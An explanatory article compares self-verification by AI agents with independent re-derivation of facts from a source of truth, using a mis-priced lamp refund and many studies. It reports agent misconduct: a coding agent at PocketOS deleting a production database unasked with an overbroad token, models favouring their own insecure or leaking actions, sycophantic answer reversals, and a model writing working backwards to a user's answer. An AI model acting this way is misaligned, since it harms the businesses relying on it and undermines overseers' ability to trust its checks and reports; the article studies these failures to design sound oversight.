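# Independent re-derivation of facts as a check on AI agent actions, compared with asking the agent to verify itself

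## An agent's proposed action and the facts it rests on

Independent re-derivation checks an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. A separate component takes a fact the action depends on, such as the price a customer paid, and works it out again from a record the agent does not control. The common alternative is self-verification, which means asking the model that produced the action whether the action is correct. Companies now let agents issue refunds, make payments and delete files. An agent can pick the right tool for such a job, fill in every field properly, and still act on false information.

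### Agents, tool calls and proposed actions

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as databases, payment services and file systems. Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of the word on Twitter and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a proposal for adding checks to such loops, point out that in the usual design one model picks the strategy, picks and formats each action, and then judges whether the result is good enough. In this design, no component outside the loop can reject its output.

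A tool is a piece of functionality that a developer describes to the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives examples such as fetching the weather, reading account details and issuing refunds for lost orders. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool. It names the tool and fills in the arguments, which for a refund might be an order number, an item and an amount.

A tool call does nothing until other software runs it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application runs the call and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another call.

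A check can prevent an action only if it happens after the agent requests the action and before the action is executed. A proposed action is a specific tool call, with its parameters, that the agent has requested but that has not yet run. Some tools give the developer no chance to check the call first. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time the application receives the response. A refund tool, by contrast, is typically written and run by the company that uses it. A check doesn't have to stop every call. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) lets calls that only read data run as usual and holds back those that change something, which it calls writes.

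### A refund and its premises

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles returns. A customer bought two lamps at $40.00 each and a shade at $25.50, got 10% off the whole order, and paid $94.95.

| | List price | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | $40.00 | $36.00 |
| Lamp | $40.00 | $36.00 |
| Shade | $25.50 | $22.95 |
| Whole order | $105.50 | $94.95 |

A customer returns one lamp. The shop's rule is to refund the price paid minus any earlier refund. The customer paid $36.00 and has had no earlier refund, so the shop owes $36.00, but the agent proposes refunding $40.00.

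The mistake is easy to make because the order lists the lamp at $40.00, and a clerk in a hurry might type the same number. The call itself also looks fine, since the order exists, the tool is the right one, and the amount is plausible.

The error is in a premise, a fact that must be true for the proposed action to be right. The refund has several premises: the order belongs to this customer, the lamp came from this order, the lamp has arrived back, nobody has already refunded it, and the customer paid the amount that the agent wants to return. Only the last of these is false here, and most of them do not appear in the tool call.

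Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, give the idea a formal shape for agents that write software. They write φ(a) for the set of statements that an action *a* implicitly assumes, and test each statement *p* against the current state *s* of the environment with a probe ψ(p, s). The set of false assumptions is then

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

and the action is faulty in their sense if that set has anything in it. One of their examples is a line of code that imports something called `env` from a module that only offers `Env`. Their definition is narrower than the one the refund needs, because they look for premises whose falsity stops the action from working as intended at all. A refund of $40.00 works perfectly well. The structure carries over all the same: an action, a set of things it takes for granted, and a way to test each of them against the world.

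Writing down φ(a) is harder than it looks. Oh and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the amount of the bill and reads the guest list on the invitation, and both are correct. But one guest had cancelled by message, and the agent never tested the premise that everyone on the list came.

### Why the error costs more in an action

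False premises also do harm in text. If a chatbot tells a customer to expect $40.00, the customer will be unhappy to receive $36.00. But a person reads the text before anything else happens, and can doubt it, look it up or ignore it. According to Oh and colleagues, a user can ignore a flawed chat reply, while a flawed action changes the environment and may be hard to reverse.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) uses the term silent failure for an action that takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error. For example, an agent might replace lines 40 to 52 in a file whose contents have since shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success, and the damage is discovered much later, if at all. A misspelt command, by contrast, tends to produce an error message that the agent can use to recover.

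Whether a wrong refund raises an error depends on the tool. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool policy-permissive if it executes any well-formed call, even one whose result the company's policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy's conditions and returns an error if they aren't met. If the shop's refund tool is policy-permissive, it pays out $40.00 instead of the correct $36.00, the agent reports that the job is done, and a manager who reads the conversation afterwards sees no sign of a mistake. The wrong figure also goes into the order's history, and because the shop's rule subtracts earlier refunds, it will affect the calculation the next time the customer makes a claim on that lamp.

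When an agent handles money, timing is also a problem. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that separates jobs such as writing a report from jobs such as trading currency. The client can withhold the fee for a report until someone has verified it. An agent that trades currency needs the client's capital before anyone can verify the outcome, so a misread parameter causes an immediate loss. Four dollars on a lamp is a mild case, and the shop could ask the customer for it back, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

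### Permission, truth and wisdom

A reviewer can ask whether the rules permit a proposed action, whether its premises are true, and whether it is wise. People conflate these three questions, and a lot of software for checking agents addresses only one.

Permission concerns who may do what. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud services, allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The software that applies such rules intercepts each call outside the agent's own code, which according to AWS makes enforcement reliable however the developer built the agent. This is a real protection, but if John is the user, the rule allows a $400.00 refund for the lamp as well as the $40.00 one, because it checks the user's identity and the arguments of the call, not the price the customer paid.

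An action can also be unauthorized even when the facts it rests on are true. Luitel (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent places the order anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, and the shirt may well cost less than $30, but the user had forbidden the purchase.

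Whether an action is wise is a matter of judgment and can't be settled by looking it up in a database. A refund of $36.00 could be within the rules and correctly calculated, but the shop might still do better to offer a replacement lamp or give a regular customer the extra four dollars as a courtesy.

Re-derivation addresses only the question about premises, not the other two. Althoubi similarly limits his own checker to testing whether an action as written can take effect validly, not whether the intended change is the right one. In practice, checking premises overlaps with checking permission, because many rules depend on facts. The airline in Reddy and colleagues' experiments allows a cancellation only under certain conditions of fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown, so anyone who enforces the rule has to look those things up. Likewise, nobody can apply the shop's rule "Refund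 the price paid" without first establishing what that price was.

A deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, went wrong on all three counts. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in The Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* how a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The agent met a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which nobody had asked it to do. Railway's system permitted the call because the agent used an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains but that, unknown to him, authorized every operation. The deletion rested on the false premise that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, a copy of the system for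 testing, when it actually held live customer data and the backups.

Before the call ran, a lookup of which environments shared that volume would have tested the premise. A narrower token would have blocked the call for lack of permission, even if nobody knew what the volume held. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed. The model generated that reply after the fact, so it is much weaker evidence than the breadth of the token. Reports disagree about the damage. According to The Financial Express, Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, but Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that several months of data were not fully recoverable.

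### Four ways to check the $40.00

A checker is the program, model or person that gives a verdict on a proposed action. Without assigning staff to every return, the shop can check the refund in four ways, which differ in what the checker receives.

- It can ask the agent in the same conversation, where the checker sees everything so far, including the customer's message, the tool results and the reasoning that ended in $40.00.
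- It can ask the same model in a fresh context, a new conversation in which the checker sees the proposed refund and any records the shop attaches, but none of the work that led to it.
- It can ask another model, which sees whatever the shop sends, either the bare proposal with the records or the whole conversation, and reads it with different training behind it.
- It can have a program read the order record, in which case the checker sees the tool call and the shop's own entries for prices, discount and earlier refunds, and nothing of the agent's reasoning.

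Self-verification means asking the model that produced an answer or action to judge whether it is correct. This includes asking in a new conversation, since the same model answers. Afoud and Wu instead require a verdict from a component distinct from the one that did the work. They prefer a separate model but accept a new call to a model with restricted input as distinct enough. The disagreement matters only if a new conversation removes the errors of the old one, which is an empirical question.

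The case for a separate model is popular in business. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, quotes Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, who compares the arrangement to a newsroom with a writer and an editor whose sole job is to find the writer's mistakes. "You don't want AI to grade its own work," she says. However, a second model with no access to the facts can only judge whether the first model's output is plausible, and $40.00 for a lamp listed at $40.00 would look plausible even if it were wrong.

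Unlike the other checkers, the program takes its facts from the order record, which is the shop's source of truth for the price paid. A source of truth is the record an organisation treats as settling a fact and acts on, though the record can be wrong. Re-derivation means working out a premise again from the source of truth without using the agent's value or reasoning. Here, the program gets $36.00 from the order record, compares it with the proposed $40.00, and blocks the call.

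A program of this kind is a gate if it consists of ordinary program logic and the agent cannot override its verdict. Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

and the database state is what the sample rule for John's refunds lacks. A gate makes no call to a model and changes no data.

Re-derivation does not require a program, and some programs that check an agent's action do not re-derive anything. A clerk who opens the order and calculates the amount without looking at the agent's figure has re-derived the premise. A model in a fresh context could do the same if it had the order number and could read the database. But a program that compares the proposed $40.00 with a "price paid" field that the agent filled in earlier has not re-derived the premise, however strict its logic, because both values came from the agent.

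If a program can compute the refund, the shop doesn't need the agent to propose an amount. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, a refund tool takes no order number from the model because the application's code supplies it. This advice is sound for the amount in the lamp case, and a shop that follows it has moved the re-derivation inside the tool. But the other premises still have to be established. Someone or something must determine that the customer returned the lamp and not the shade, and if the agent gets this wrong, the code will correctly compute the price of the wrong item.

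## How an agent verifies itself, and how well

The simplest way to check the $40.00 refund is to ask the agent that proposed it whether the amount is right. The conversation already contains the order, the discount and the shop's rule, so the shop doesn't need an extra program or a second connection to its database. If the agent copied the list price and overlooked the 10% discount, it could find the mistake by rereading the order.

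Self-verification is also promising in theory because many problems are harder to solve than to check. A sudoku can take half an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. If checking is also easier for language models, an agent could catch errors that it couldn't avoid making. A model can also judge things for which no record exists, such as whether a message to an angry customer answers the complaint.

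### A follow-up question

The simplest way to have an agent verify itself is to ask it "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, responded to such a message. A simulated user asked a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as a multiple-choice science question, and then challenged the model's answer. The model either confirmed its answer or changed it. The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations and compared the models' accuracy before and after the challenge.

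On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Every model got worse. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points, while Claude 1.3 lost 35.1.

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. Its accuracy still fell because, on average, about 88% of its original answers were right. Out of every 100 answers, it changed roughly nine that were right and only three or four of the roughly 12 that were wrong.

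If a shop's agent gets nearly every refund right, then by the same arithmetic, most of the refunds it withdrew under questioning would be correct. If the shop then pays the agent's new amount, it replaces correct refunds with wrong ones, but if it holds the refund for a clerk instead, it only wastes the clerk's time.

Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after the challenge "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither message contains any information about the question, so the extra loss must come from the disagreement. Laban and colleagues attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with whatever the user seems to believe. They also trained one small open model on artificial conversations of this kind, which reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60%.

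### Critique and revision

A more thorough method is to have the model look for faults in its answer before it answers again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the usual procedure. The model answers a question, is prompted to review its answer and report any problems, and is then asked the question again with the review included in the prompt. One round takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five.

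On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of reviewing its answers and 89.0% after two, or 13 fewer correct answers than at first. GPT-3.5's score barely changed on the same problems, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to how those experiments decided when to stop. The experimenters compared each answer with the known solution and stopped as soon as the two matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. But the rule requires knowing the right answer already, and a shop that knows the right refund doesn't need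 to ask the agent to reconsider.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected to the prompts because an instruction to find problems with an answer suggests that it has some. In their example, a model correctly chose "field" as the place to find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with that answer and improve it, the model switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when given a neutral request to verify the answer. Liu and colleagues also recommend setting the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero.

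The two changes removed most of the harm but produced little gain. GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.49% on CommonSenseQA when it gave its reasons before its verdict, and to 76.00% when it gave the verdict first. Its score fell slightly when it answered without any reasoning and then gave its verdict before its reasons. The two papers' results are compatible despite their opposite titles. Huang and colleagues had also tried simply asking GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer, which lowered its GSM8K score by half a point, compared with 3.5 points after one round with their default prompt.

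Some newer procedures are much more elaborate, such as the one Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose for agents in *Verify Before You Commit*. The model produces several lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from the assumptions, and a selection step keeps a varied subset. An audit then checks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions and contradictions, and identifies the step where each fault occurs. The model repairs only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats until it finds no faults.

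An audit like this could plausibly catch the lamp error. In the step "the customer paid $40.00", the agent assumes that the customer paid the list price, which the discount in the order contradicts. The measured gains are moderate, however. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 34.8% of the time when asked directly, 40.8% with ordinary critique and revision, and 43.7% with the full audit. All the models tested were small, and they answered questions rather than taking actions. The audit also relies on the evidence that the agent has already gathered, so it could miss the error if the agent opened the wrong customer's order and reasoned correctly from it.

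### When judging is easier than producing

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested the sudoku argument directly in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using puzzles that a short program can check perfectly. In graph colouring, for example, the solver has to colour a network of points so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can be hard, but checking one only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link.

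GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct. If it judged the solution incorrect, its criticism was sent back to the solver for another attempt, up to 15 rounds in all. In a second arrangement, a sound verifier, a program whose verdict is always right, judged the solutions instead. Each arrangement was tested on 100 problems of each type.

| Puzzle | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as judge | Solved with a sound verifier (verdict only) | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
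|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's judgment alone. In graph colouring, it accepted 6.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 95.8% of the right ones. It was therefore rejecting nearly everything, and right solutions slightly more often than wrong ones. Anyone who assesses a checker only by the errors it stops would miss this problem. For example, a checker that blocks every refund also stops every bad refund.

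Blocksworld, where the task is to plan a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, is the exception and the study's best result for self-verification. GPT-4 judged these plans reasonably well, and using its own criticism raised the number of problems it solved from 40 to 55. With feedback from the sound verifier, it solved 60 when told only whether a plan was correct, and 87 when also told the first faulty move.

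Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the objects and actions disguised. A plan is equally easy to check in either version by following the rules, but GPT-4 could do it only in the undisguised one. How easy a problem is to check in theory is therefore a poor predictor of whether a given model can check it. Familiar wording seems to have mattered more. Refunds are a familiar subject, which should help the agent, but a shop's odd product codes and its own discount rules may make the task more like the disguised puzzle.

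Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without criticism. They asked it the same question up to 15 times and used the sound verifier to pick out a correct answer if there was one. GPT-4 solved 40 of the colouring problems this way, about as many as with feedback. Most of the benefit came from a reliable verdict, and the content of the criticism added little outside Blocksworld.

### Training a model to check itself

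All these experiments, including the 2026 audit by Yuan and colleagues, used models from 2023 and 2024. Since then, developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that reinforcement learning made self-correction usable, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, did not. Among the methods it reviews, SCoRe trains a model across several turns of a conversation, and S²R separates the part that judges an answer from the part that corrects it.

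Training can also target only the model's judgment. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model solves problems, the researchers filter and balance its solutions, and the model then learns to judge whether each one is correct. A program compares each verdict with a reference and issues the reward. According to the paper, this training alone also made the model better at solving problems.

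This is a change from 2023, when researchers mostly tried to get models to correct themselves by prompting them. But the reward depends on knowing the right answers during training, and there is no reference answer when the agent is at work. A model trained this way can learn to look for overlooked discounts, but it can't learn what a particular customer paid last Tuesday.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now check themselves without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open models on competition mathematics. They split the models' working into steps and used GPT-5 to label them. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on the working, and in one model, Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result.

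Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Long and colleagues then built a system that looks up the results of similar past rechecks and prompts the model to move on if they rarely found an error. This reduced the text the models generated by up to 20.3% without loss of accuracy.

The 85% to 95% is weak evidence, because if most intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker would confirm most of them. The shop would need to know how many wrong results survived a recheck, and that number is missing. The savings are better evidence, because they show that the models could skip many of their checks and do just as well.

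### Questions answered without the draft in view

A model that rereads its own mistake tends to repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a procedure around this problem. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the individual facts in it.
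3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, someone asks ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, and its list includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

In the joint version of the third step, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in view. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. On a difficult task, listing members of Wikipedia categories, 12% of the listed items were correct without any checking, 15% with the joint version and 22% with the factored one. For short biographies, a factual accuracy score rose from 55.9 without checking to 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored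 one. It reached 71.4 when an additional prompt had the model compare each answer with the draft.

The strongest support for the basic idea of self-verification in the 2023 work comes from a test in which Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names were right, but when the researchers asked a separate question about each name, Llama answered about 70% correctly. Much of the time, the model had the relevant fact available and still produced a wrong list.

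Open questions also did better than yes-or-no questions that stated the fact (22% against 19% on the category task). In some informal examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the stated fact whether or not it was true. For the refund, this suggests asking "What did the customer pay for this lamp?" rather than "Did the customer pay $40.00 for this lamp?"

This procedure is limited because the model answers from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without external data, the procedure may confirm a wrong answer. No model has memorised what this customer paid for the lamp, so if the separate prompt contains only the question, the answer will be a guess. If the prompt also contains the order record, the model could work out $36.00, but then it would be re-deriving the premise.

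### The same model in a fresh context

Whether a new call to the same model counts as a separate check, as Afoud and Wu allow, depends on how much a new conversation changes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured this by showing models the same action in different places and asking for a rating. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

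- In the same turn, the model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.
- With a previous turn, the action stands in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In a fresh context, the user presents the action in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.

The researchers use "self-attribution bias" to mean a more favourable rating in the first two arrangements than in the fresh context. One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The models wrote patches (code meant to fix a problem) and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Each problem comes with automatic tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked.

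They summarised the ratings with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. These figures appear to be for GPT-5's patches, not an average over the ten models. Given a working patch and a failing one, the model rated the failing patch higher in about 1 in 100 pairs in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. Most of the drop in AUROC came from higher ratings for failing patches, while ratings for working patches changed little.

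In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered the model into writing something insecure, then asked whether the patch should go ahead. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared to be its own work as in a fresh context. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak looked like its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

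Telling the models who wrote the patch made little difference to their ratings. In a fresh context, the average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The ratings depended instead on where the patch appeared in the conversation, together with whether the model had actually written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patch appeared in one of Claude's own earlier turns.

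A developer who tests a self-check on prepared examples will therefore probably see a score of about 0.99, and then deploy a check that scores 0.89 on the agent's own work.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

The judge in the fresh context separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly (0.99), even though it had no access to the test results and no training that the writer lacked. GPT-5 evidently could recognise its own bad patches, but the earlier conversation got in the way. Kvochko's rule against self-grading is therefore too broad. If the shop wants a self-check, it should pay for a new conversation. A follow-up question costs less, because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text, but the model judges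 less accurately.

This result can't be applied directly to the refund, for two reasons. The first is that AUROC only measures whether the ratings are in the right order. A check that blocks actions also needs a cut-off, which someone has to choose.

The other is that a competent reader can often tell whether a patch works from the problem and the code alone, whereas a proposal to refund $40.00 for a lamp does not show the discount. A fresh context removes the influence of the agent's earlier reasoning, but the judge still depends on the information the shop attaches. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues were also short and simple, and did not cover long sessions with many turns.

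### Noticing a wrong value in the middle of a task

Rating a single action on request is fairly easy for an agent. In ordinary work, it reads a tool's result, fits it into its plan and carries on, so it must notice unprompted when something is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) examined how often agents do notice. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings, and inserted at most one fault into each run. It ran 1,920 trials across six models.

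In three of the faults, the tool returned an explicit error message because it had timed out, no longer existed, or had a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool reported success but returned the right type of result with the wrong content, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's in 85.9% of a sample of 92 trials.

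| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the cases where there was none, so some of the detections behind the 58.8% figure were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a wrong value. The rates for the three explicit errors were within a percentage point of one another, even though the errors called for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of what a tool returns.

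The lamp would be a hard case by this standard, because the $40.00 refund is only 11% above the correct $36.00, a smaller error than any of the shifts tested in the experiment.

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for the same model with extended reasoning, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Detection of quiet faults alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. He tested only one sentence on one pair of models, so a better prompt might still help. He cites a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did help models spot faulty tool output. Those models were judging a single output on request, and he suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent is also carrying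 out a plan.

Kraishan compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault. Both versions recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3 and small for DeepSeek, and three pairs are too few to establish a rule. None of these models was among the newest by October 2026, and stronger ones may well notice more problems.

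In Kraishan's quiet failures, the returned value was wrong but the underlying data stayed correct. The fault occurred only once, so reading the same record again would have produced the right number. The line added to the prompt was an instruction to compare the result with the agent's expectations, not to read the record again. An agent that expects the customer to have paid $40.00 will therefore accept a returned value of $40.00, even when the record shows a different amount.

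## Why an agent is a weak check on its own arithmetic

An agent that checks a refund by repeating its own calculation won't catch an input it left out. For the lamp, the agent calculates a $40.00 refund from the $40.00 price but omits the discount. The arithmetic is correct, so repeating it gives $40.00 every time and makes the wrong refund look better confirmed.

### Three kinds of wrong number

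A wrong number can come from wrong inputs, a wrong formula or a wrong calculation. Any of these could make the lamp refund wrong. The correct refund is $40.00 less 10%, or $36.00.

| Error | What the agent does | Refund it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Takes the list price for the price paid | $40.00 |
| Wrong formula | Subtracts the discount on the whole order, $10.55, from one lamp | $29.45 |
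| Wrong calculation | Works out 90% of $40.00 as $34.00 | $34.00 |

Repeating the sum can catch only an error in the calculation. A wrong input is harder to distinguish from a wrong formula. An agent that proposes a $40.00 refund may have mistaken the list price for the price paid, or it may have known about the discount and thought that the shop refunds list prices. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so repeating it would not reveal the mistake.

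Test scores rarely show which kind of error a model makes. As *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, sets of word problems such as GSM8K grade the final answer, which depends on understanding, planning and calculation together. Someone has to read the wrong answers to find out which of these failed.

Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, did this for questions about money. They wrote 1,800 questions on fees, interest and payments from real credit card agreements, and then sorted 50 wrong answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Of these, 35 applied the wrong formula or contract rule, 27 missed a condition, and only 7 contained a calculation error, such as a miscounted number of days between two dates. (One answer could have several faults.)

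One of the agreements sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. A model that answers $12 for a balance of $600 has multiplied correctly but missed the $15 minimum.

Hiray and colleagues also looked for features of a question that predicted whether GPT-OSS-120B would answer it correctly. Questions that required a comparison, such as choosing the greater of two fees, had odds of a correct answer about 74% lower. Each extra step of computation was associated with odds about 39% higher, perhaps because longer questions force the model to apply the contract's conditions one by one. The shop's refund rule involves many conditions but little arithmetic, so the model would be more likely to misapply the rule than to miscalculate the amount.

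*FinMMDocR* (2025), a test built on financial documents, shows a similar pattern. Of 100 errors, 5 were calculation errors, and the most common problem was misreading the documents.

### How a language model adds

Language models still make calculation errors, and these differ from a clerk's. People add on paper from right to left because each column may carry into the next. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the leading digits before the columns that determine the carry.

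Researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel processes. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

Other models represent numbers differently. The three mid-sized models studied in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* place numbers along a helix and add two numbers by manipulating their helices.

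*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a simple account of how a carry goes wrong. The model forms a noisy estimate of the amount to carry and rounds it down:

ĉ = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Here ĉ is the carry that the model uses, Φ is the exact amount before rounding, and ε is random noise. For two-digit numbers, Φ is the sum of the last digits divided by ten. In 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so Φ is 1.5, and a little noise doesn't change the carry. In 36 + 54, they add up to 10, so Φ is 1.0, and slight downward noise makes the carry 0 and the answer 80 instead of 90.

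Errors in much larger models fit this account fairly well. Bie, Dick and colleagues (*AI-rithmetic*, 2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of Claude's errors were what they call close carries, where the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini more often misaligned the numbers, as if one had been shifted by a few places.

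For some models, errors on close carries appeared to be independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, it gets a sum with 15 close carries right 86% of the time. About one column in five produces a close carry, so a sum of five-digit prices has about one, and the same model would get 99% of those sums right.

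The account does not extend to multiplication, which the lamp's 10% discount requires. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the account on small open models in *Close enough?* and found that it predicted the errors worse than a flat line. In one model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size on the lamp would be about 40 cents, which neither a clerk nor a second model would notice without redoing the multiplication.

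### Asking the model to explain its sum

A manager who asks an agent how it arrived at a figure may not learn the method it used. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers had traced a different one. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process, so it may not have any access to its own method.

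An explanation can still be useful if the shop treats it as a list of claims to check. For example, the shop can compare "I took 10% off the list price" with the order. But a tidy explanation is no evidence that the model followed the steps it describes, and a wrong answer can come with a tidy explanation just as easily as a right one.

Working that a model writes out before its answer is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use each step when it writes the next. But the model can also work backwards from an answer it has been given. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute unaided, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine to make the result 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer,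 the model's working changed to match. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

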